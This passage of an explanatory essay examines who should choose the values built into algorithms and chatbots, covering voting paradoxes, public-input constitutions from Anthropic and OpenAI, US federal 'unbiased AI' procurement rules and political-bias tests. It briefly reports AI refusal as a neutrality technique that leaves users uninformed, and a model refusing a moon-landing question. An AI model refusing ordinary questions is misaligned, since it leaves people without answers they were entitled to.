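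Sceptics object that values can't be reduced to weights. Adding up ratings scores each post separately, but participants in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) judged their news feeds as a whole and cared about balance. Twenty appeals for flood volunteers might each score well but make a poor feed together. A simple sum also can't represent a preference for caring that applies only to political posts.

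Engineers can handle both examples with a more complicated formula, such as one that lowers a post's score if it resembles the posts above it. So the sceptics are wrong if they mean that no formula could capture such preferences. They have a stronger case against the ratings that go into the formula. A rating of 6 for caring is a language model's estimate of how caring a text is, and once attention depends on that rating, people have a reason to write text that scores well. Companies can update the ratings as writers adapt, much as search engines respond to spam, but they will always have to keep adjusting the weights.

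Structural critics object that adjusting an algorithm leaves the causes of inequality untouched. If Meta showed every ad for mechanics to equal numbers of women and men, this would not make training affordable or garages more welcoming to women. A company might also adjust its feed to look responsible while its business still depends on keeping people's attention. The experiments partly support these critics, since even six months of altered feeds changed people's feelings by only a degree or two.

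Stray and colleagues reply that a platform's algorithm is part of the structure. If every user's feed rewarded constructive posts, politicians and journalists would have a reason to write them. Experiments on a few thousand scattered users cannot detect this effect. It is plausible but untested, and such feeds would also reward posts that only sound constructive.

The structural argument is also stronger for some algorithms than for others. A feed is one of many influences on how people feel about politics, so changing it has a limited effect. But when an algorithm determines who hears about a job or gets extra medical care, its output is one of the causes of inequality, and correcting it changes what people receive.

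## Who decides which values society wants?

Somebody has to choose the values that go into an algorithm, however well a company can build them in. The natural answer is that society should choose, but people sometimes disagree in such a way that, for every option, a majority would prefer a different one.

### A vote that nobody wins

In the country from the earlier example, women are 15% of engineers, 25% of the people in web pictures of engineers and 50% of adults. Suppose its people vote on what share of women an image search engine should show in pictures of engineers, and three equal groups rank the options as follows.

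| What the group cares about | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tampering with what is on the web | 25% | 15% | 50% |
| A true picture or, failing that, an openly ideal one | 15% | 50% | 25% |
| As many women as possible | 50% | 25% | 15% |

Two groups out of three prefer 25% to 15%, two prefer 15% to 50%, and two prefer 50% to 25%. Whatever the search engine shows, two-thirds of the country would prefer a particular alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described such cycles in 1785. They give a lot of power to whoever organises the vote. If the company holds a vote between two options and then another between the winner and the third option, the third always wins, so the company can get any result it likes by choosing which option to save for the second vote.

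The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule removes the problem altogether. He showed that no rule can turn every possible set of people's rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking for the group while also meeting three conditions. If everybody prefers one option to another, the group's ranking must agree. How the group ranks two options must not depend on what people think of a third. And no single voter must be able to dictate the result.

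A society can still have definite preferences. If the second group preferred 25% to 50%, because 25% is closer to the true figure, 25% would beat both other options. Cycles can't occur when the options lie along a line and everyone prefers those nearer to their own favourite. Arrow's theorem also applies only to rankings. It doesn't cover a rule that adds up scores out of ten, though such a rule assumes that one person's seven means the same as another's. And nearly everyone agrees on some questions, such as whether a search engine should block images of child abuse. "The values society wants" therefore refers to something definite on some questions, while on others the result depends on the procedure.

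### Companies, users and courts

At present, companies mostly decide. They can act within hours when a chatbot gives dangerous advice, they see how people really use their products, and they may lose customers if they choose badly. But this leaves a small staff setting rules for people all over the world who never appointed them. Fisher and colleagues add that developers' incentives may not match the public good and that a few large firms hold most of the power.

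Researchers who try to align AI with social values often don't state whose values they mean. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, reviewed 281 papers on language technology from 2022 to 2025. Their annotators used each paper's title and abstract to label what a system was meant to align with, and the most common label was "underspecified".

If users choose the values for themselves, they don't have to agree. Each group in the example could set its own share of women in the pictures. But this works only when the output affects only the user. A job applicant can't adjust the settings of the employer's hiring program, and a person's choice of news affects how they vote, which affects everyone else.

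Researchers use the term "pluralistic alignment" for the attempt to serve people with conflicting values. In 2024 Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three versions of it for language models. Suppose 60% of a country's people favour compulsory voting and 40% oppose it. One kind of model would present all the reasonable views. Another would argue from whichever perspective the user asked for. A third would match the population, favouring compulsory voting in 60% of its answers. The first still requires somebody to decide which views are reasonable, the second can confirm people's prejudices, and the third reproduces present opinion, whatever its merits.

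Courts and equality bodies can settle some disputes by applying existing rights, as the Dutch institute did with Meta's job ads. Rights protect minorities who would lose a vote, and courts usually have to publish their reasons. Judges can also get ahead of public opinion. The US Supreme Court struck down bans on interracial marriage in 1967, and a year later Gallup found that only 20% of Americans approved of marriages between Black and white people. But courts rule only on cases that somebody brings, often years after the harm, and most of what a feed or chatbot does, such as showing jokes ahead of news, breaks no law.

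### What a thousand Americans wanted from a chatbot

Another possibility is to ask a sample of the public, who have no product to sell or election to win. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, tried this with 1,002 American adults. The participants matched the population in age, gender, income and region, but the survey company couldn't match them by race, and the researchers left out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants voted on rules for a chatbot and could propose their own. They submitted 1,127 statements, and the researchers kept 275 after removing those that were duplicate, nonsensical, offensive or irrelevant.

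To choose among these, a program sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. It scored each rule by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. If one group is twice as large as the other, a rule backed by 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller has about 77% support overall but scores only 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. The cut-off turned out to be about 0.72, so a rule equally popular with both groups needed about 85% support in each.

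*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. Either group could block a rule, so the objection is not quite fair, but it holds for minorities too small to form their own group. If a religious minority makes up 5% of each group and rejects a rule that everyone else supports, the rule still scores 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90.

Roughly half of the ideas in the public's rules were also in those Anthropic was using for Claude. The public's rules put more weight on objectivity, on answers that are easy to understand and on the needs of people with disabilities. Under one rule, answers should be "as unbiased and objective as possible, regardless of topic". Impartiality was one of the values these Americans wanted, although critics of neutrality sometimes contrast it with the values society wants.

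The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their written principles.

| Test | Public's principles | Anthropic's principles |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Social stereotypes | Less bias on all nine dimensions | More bias on all nine dimensions |
| Match with Americans' political opinions | 2 to 3 points lower for every political group | 2 to 3 points higher for every political group |

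The public's model matched political opinions less well, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. It answered more readily where there was evidence. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think it was real, while the other model refused to answer. Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness between the two models.

So public input didn't make the model worse, and may have made it fairer. But Huang and her colleagues had no direct measure of whether the model followed its principles. They also didn't ask participants what to do when two rules conflict, and left the model to resolve those conflicts. People are unlikely to fight about a rule that 85% of both groups support, so the method is good at finding common ground but doesn't resolve the hardest disputes.

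### OpenAI asks the world

OpenAI consulted more widely in 2025, recruiting about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, according to its *Collective alignment* (2025). About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, rather than proposing rules. One of OpenAI's models then ranked the same answers according to the company's Model Spec.

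People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may overstate how well the Model Spec matches people's preferences, because OpenAI had previously trained the ranking model on human preference data, and its rankings may partly reflect that training.

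OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, some written by a researcher and some by a model. Its internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The company didn't check with the participants that the proposals reflected what they meant, and it acknowledges that a process with so many automated parts may not seem legitimate.

OpenAI had some reason to keep the final say. Participants judged the answers to one prompt at a time, without considering, for instance, whether a more permissive rule could help someone manipulate voters on a large scale. A citizens' assembly that met for several weekends and heard from experts could consider such risks. But the organisers would still choose the experts and the questions, and the assembly could only advise unless the company promised to follow the result.

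### A government defines neutrality

An elected government has a better claim to authority than a panel of 1,000 people, because voters can remove it. A government can also bind many companies at once. But the party in power may write its own views into the rules and call them neutral.

The United States has been testing this since 23 July 2025, when President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order covers only language models that federal agencies buy. Rules for all models might be unconstitutional because, as Fisher and colleagues point out, in 2024 the Supreme Court treated companies' content moderation as protected speech.

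The first of the order's two principles, "truth-seeking", requires a model to be truthful about facts and to acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", forbids it to "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Companies can meet this visibility requirement by disclosing documents such as the model's standing instructions.

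The complaint behind the order has some basis. One of its examples is an unnamed model that changed the race or sex of popes and America's founding fathers, which matches Gemini's failure in 2024. The order is also sensible to allow disclosed judgements, because a user who knows about a model's slant can correct for it.

But the order's definition of neutrality is lopsided because it names only one ideology, which it says includes the concepts of "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". A model that accurately describes research on employers' treatment of Black applicants might satisfy the first principle but violate the second. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) calls the implications for Black communities deeply concerning.

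The word "intentionally" matters even more. A developer who leaves a stereotype in a model because it was in the training text didn't intend it, and so doesn't breach the neutrality principle, while one who removes it on purpose may. The truth-seeking principle would apply only if the stereotype led to an untruthful answer. Under the order, developers are thus expected to justify changing what a model learned but not leaving it alone, which is the double standard that Green and Zajko object to.

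Officials have reworded the principle several times since then. The White House budget office repeated both principles, without mentioning DEI, in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). It told agencies to put the principles into new contracts and to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. Sellers must provide documents about the model and a way for users to report biased answers. Agencies can also ask for bias test results and details of any changes made to comply with foreign regulations. The Department of Energy (2026) passed on the requirements in an acquisition letter that May.

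The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, drafted three versions of a standard contract clause. The first, in March 2026, gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma. The second, in June, omitted the example, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). In August, Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies still had objections, including to the "unbiased AI principles".

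| Date | Document | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Executive order | No favouring of "dogmas such as DEI" |
| December 2025 | Budget office's memo | The same principle without the example |
| March 2026 | GSA's first draft | The example returns |
| June 2026 | GSA's second draft | The example goes again |
| October 2026 | GSA's final clause | "Reasonable efforts" to be accurate and objective |

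*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final version of the GSA's AI contract clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on building in ideological judgements. But the government may run automated tests for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and may suspend a model at any time. This gives officials more freedom to decide what counts as ideological, even though companies have less to promise. The clause took effect on 19 October, but formal rulemaking is still to come, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The Pentagon issued its own guidance supporting truth-seeking and ideological neutrality the same month (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

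The GSA responded to criticism, though much of that criticism came from the companies that sell the models. The changes also show that an official definition of neutrality can be unstable, even under one president.

### Getting closer to neutral

Fisher and colleagues argue that political neutrality is impossible because inaction favours the stronger side, a midpoint between left and right is itself a political position, and the ideal of neutrality rests on values such as tolerance. But they follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in holding that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and they propose eight ways to approximate it.

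| Technique | What the model or company does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declines to answer | The user learns nothing |
| Avoidance | Gives related facts but no direct answer | The facts chosen can suggest a view |
| Reasonable pluralism | Sets out all reasonable views | Somebody must decide what is reasonable |
| Output transparency | Labels a slanted answer as slanted | The answer can still influence people |
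| Uniform neutrality | Answers alike whoever is asking | It can't tailor answers to the user |
| Reflective neutrality | Matches the user's own leaning | It can reinforce the user's biases |
| System transparency | Publishes the model's overall leaning | The leaning remains |
| Neutrality through diversity | Many models with different leanings compete | Contradictory answers can confuse people |

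Their example of avoidance shows how caution can favour the status quo. A user asks what share of the budget should go to schools, and the model replies that the current share is 30%. The model has taken no side, but the user may read the figure as an endorsement. A model that always answered by describing current policy would give that policy an advantage.

When the researchers tested models from 2024 and early 2025, GPT-4o presented several views in 99.3% of its answers to questions of political opinion, while the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took a side in about 21%. The researchers also asked about rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, where they wanted a plain answer. GPT-4o gave one 64.6% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints in 68.8% of cases. Balance was a fault here, since few people would want a chatbot to give both sides of slavery,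 which the declaration forbids. The researchers decided which questions were still open in this test, a choice that somebody has to make.

Companies also test their own models for political bias. In October 2025 OpenAI published results from about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with each question worded to reflect several political slants. Its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors, and OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed any political bias. A month later Anthropic published a test using 1,350 pairs of prompts, such as a request to argue for a policy and another to argue against it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the two sides even-handedly in 94% of pairs, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. All these models now have successors.

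Each company wrote its own definition of bias and used AI models as graders, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Paired prompts are still a good way to catch a model that writes a warm essay for one party and a grudging one for the other, but they can't catch unfairness to a view that neither party holds. If both main parties in a country oppose giving prisoners the vote, a model can treat the parties equally and never mention the case for it.

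### Does correcting a model impose a minority's values?

Conservatives often object that the people who correct algorithms are few and unrepresentative, and that when these people remove a stereotype or balance a set of pictures, they replace what most people say and do with their own ideals. The evidence gives this objection some support, since post-trained models in 2023 gave answers to opinion polls that were closest to those of educated, well-paid liberals.

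Frank Filingeri, a freelance writer, goes further in RealClearPolitics' *The Algorithmic Tilt* (2026). He argues that AI would lean left even if nobody adjusted it, because it mirrors news outlets, universities and encyclopedias that have become more progressive. He thinks this protects the establishment and the status quo. He offers no data for this, and he claims that such tools were a main driver of socialist ideas over the past decade, which is hard to believe of chatbots because most people had not used one until about four years ago. Like critics on the left, he thinks the algorithm copies whoever is in charge, but he disagrees with them about who that is.

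His argument also weakens the case against correction. If the training text is already slanted, a model that copies it won't be neutral, and somebody would have to correct the model to make it fair to conservatives.

Critics of neutrality argue that leaving an algorithm alone also imposes values, those of the people who wrote the most text and clicked the most links. They are right, so someone has to choose which values an algorithm follows. But that doesn't justify any particular correction or give an engineer the right to choose for everybody.

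Some corrections are much easier to defend than others. Anyone who thought extra care should go to the sickest patients, whatever their politics, had a reason to approve when the hospital program began to predict health as well as costs. Showing equal numbers of female and male engineers depends on a more disputed premise, that pictures should encourage people instead of informing them. The more disputed the premise, the stronger the reason to put the decision to the public or leave it to users.

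### When the chosen values are wrong

Even a nearly unanimous public can be mistaken. In 1958 Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people, and in 2021 it found that 94% did. If engineers in 1958 had trained a chatbot on principles that a large majority endorsed, it might well have advised interracial couples to separate, and few people would have objected.

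Choosing values deliberately can therefore preserve a society's errors as well as its ideals, and in one respect it is worse than learning them from behaviour. A program that keeps learning from people will eventually change as they do, unless a feedback loop like the one Qiu and colleagues describe holds their opinions in place. Written principles change only when somebody rewrites them. If a chatbot teaches those principles to hundreds of millions of people, it may also delay the change of opinion that would lead people to rewrite them. A later survey of the public's values would then partly measure the chatbot's influence.

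Making values easy to change isn't a complete answer, because public opinion can also get worse. Countries make constitutional rights hard to amend for this reason. A sensible system would probably have a few protections that are hard to remove and many ordinary rules that people review often. OpenAI's system is a little like this. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as an evolving document with a process for changing its parts, but OpenAI is less likely to adopt the public's suggestions for its highest-ranking rules.

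An expiry date is a simple way to force a review. The budget office's memo on unbiased AI lapses in December 2027, two years after its issue, unless the office's director decides otherwise. Having several models with different values also helps, because a mistake in one is less likely to affect everyone.

A more ambitious proposal is to have AI anticipate moral change. In 2024 Tianyi Qiu and colleagues released ProgressGym, which uses nine centuries of text and models trained on different periods to test whether an algorithm can follow changing values, predict future ones and account for its own influence on them. Following changes in values is useful, but predicting which values people will hold doesn't show that those values are better. A system that extrapolated from Pennsylvania in the 1830s, where delegates had just decided to deny Black men the vote, could have predicted further exclusion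 and treated it as progress.

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, thinks looking for a final answer is a mistake. He compares an AI system to an agent, such as an employee or a lawyer, who acts for someone else, called the principal. An algorithm can have many principals, including the company that owns it, its users and the people it affects, and serving one of them well may harm another. He therefore asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs, and wants institutions that keep revisiting the question and let the affected people contest the answer.

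His example is predictive policing, where the residents of heavily patrolled areas bear most of the consequences and are least able to get the program corrected. A right to object would help them only if they could also find out how the program works, and if somebody had the power to change it when their objections were right.
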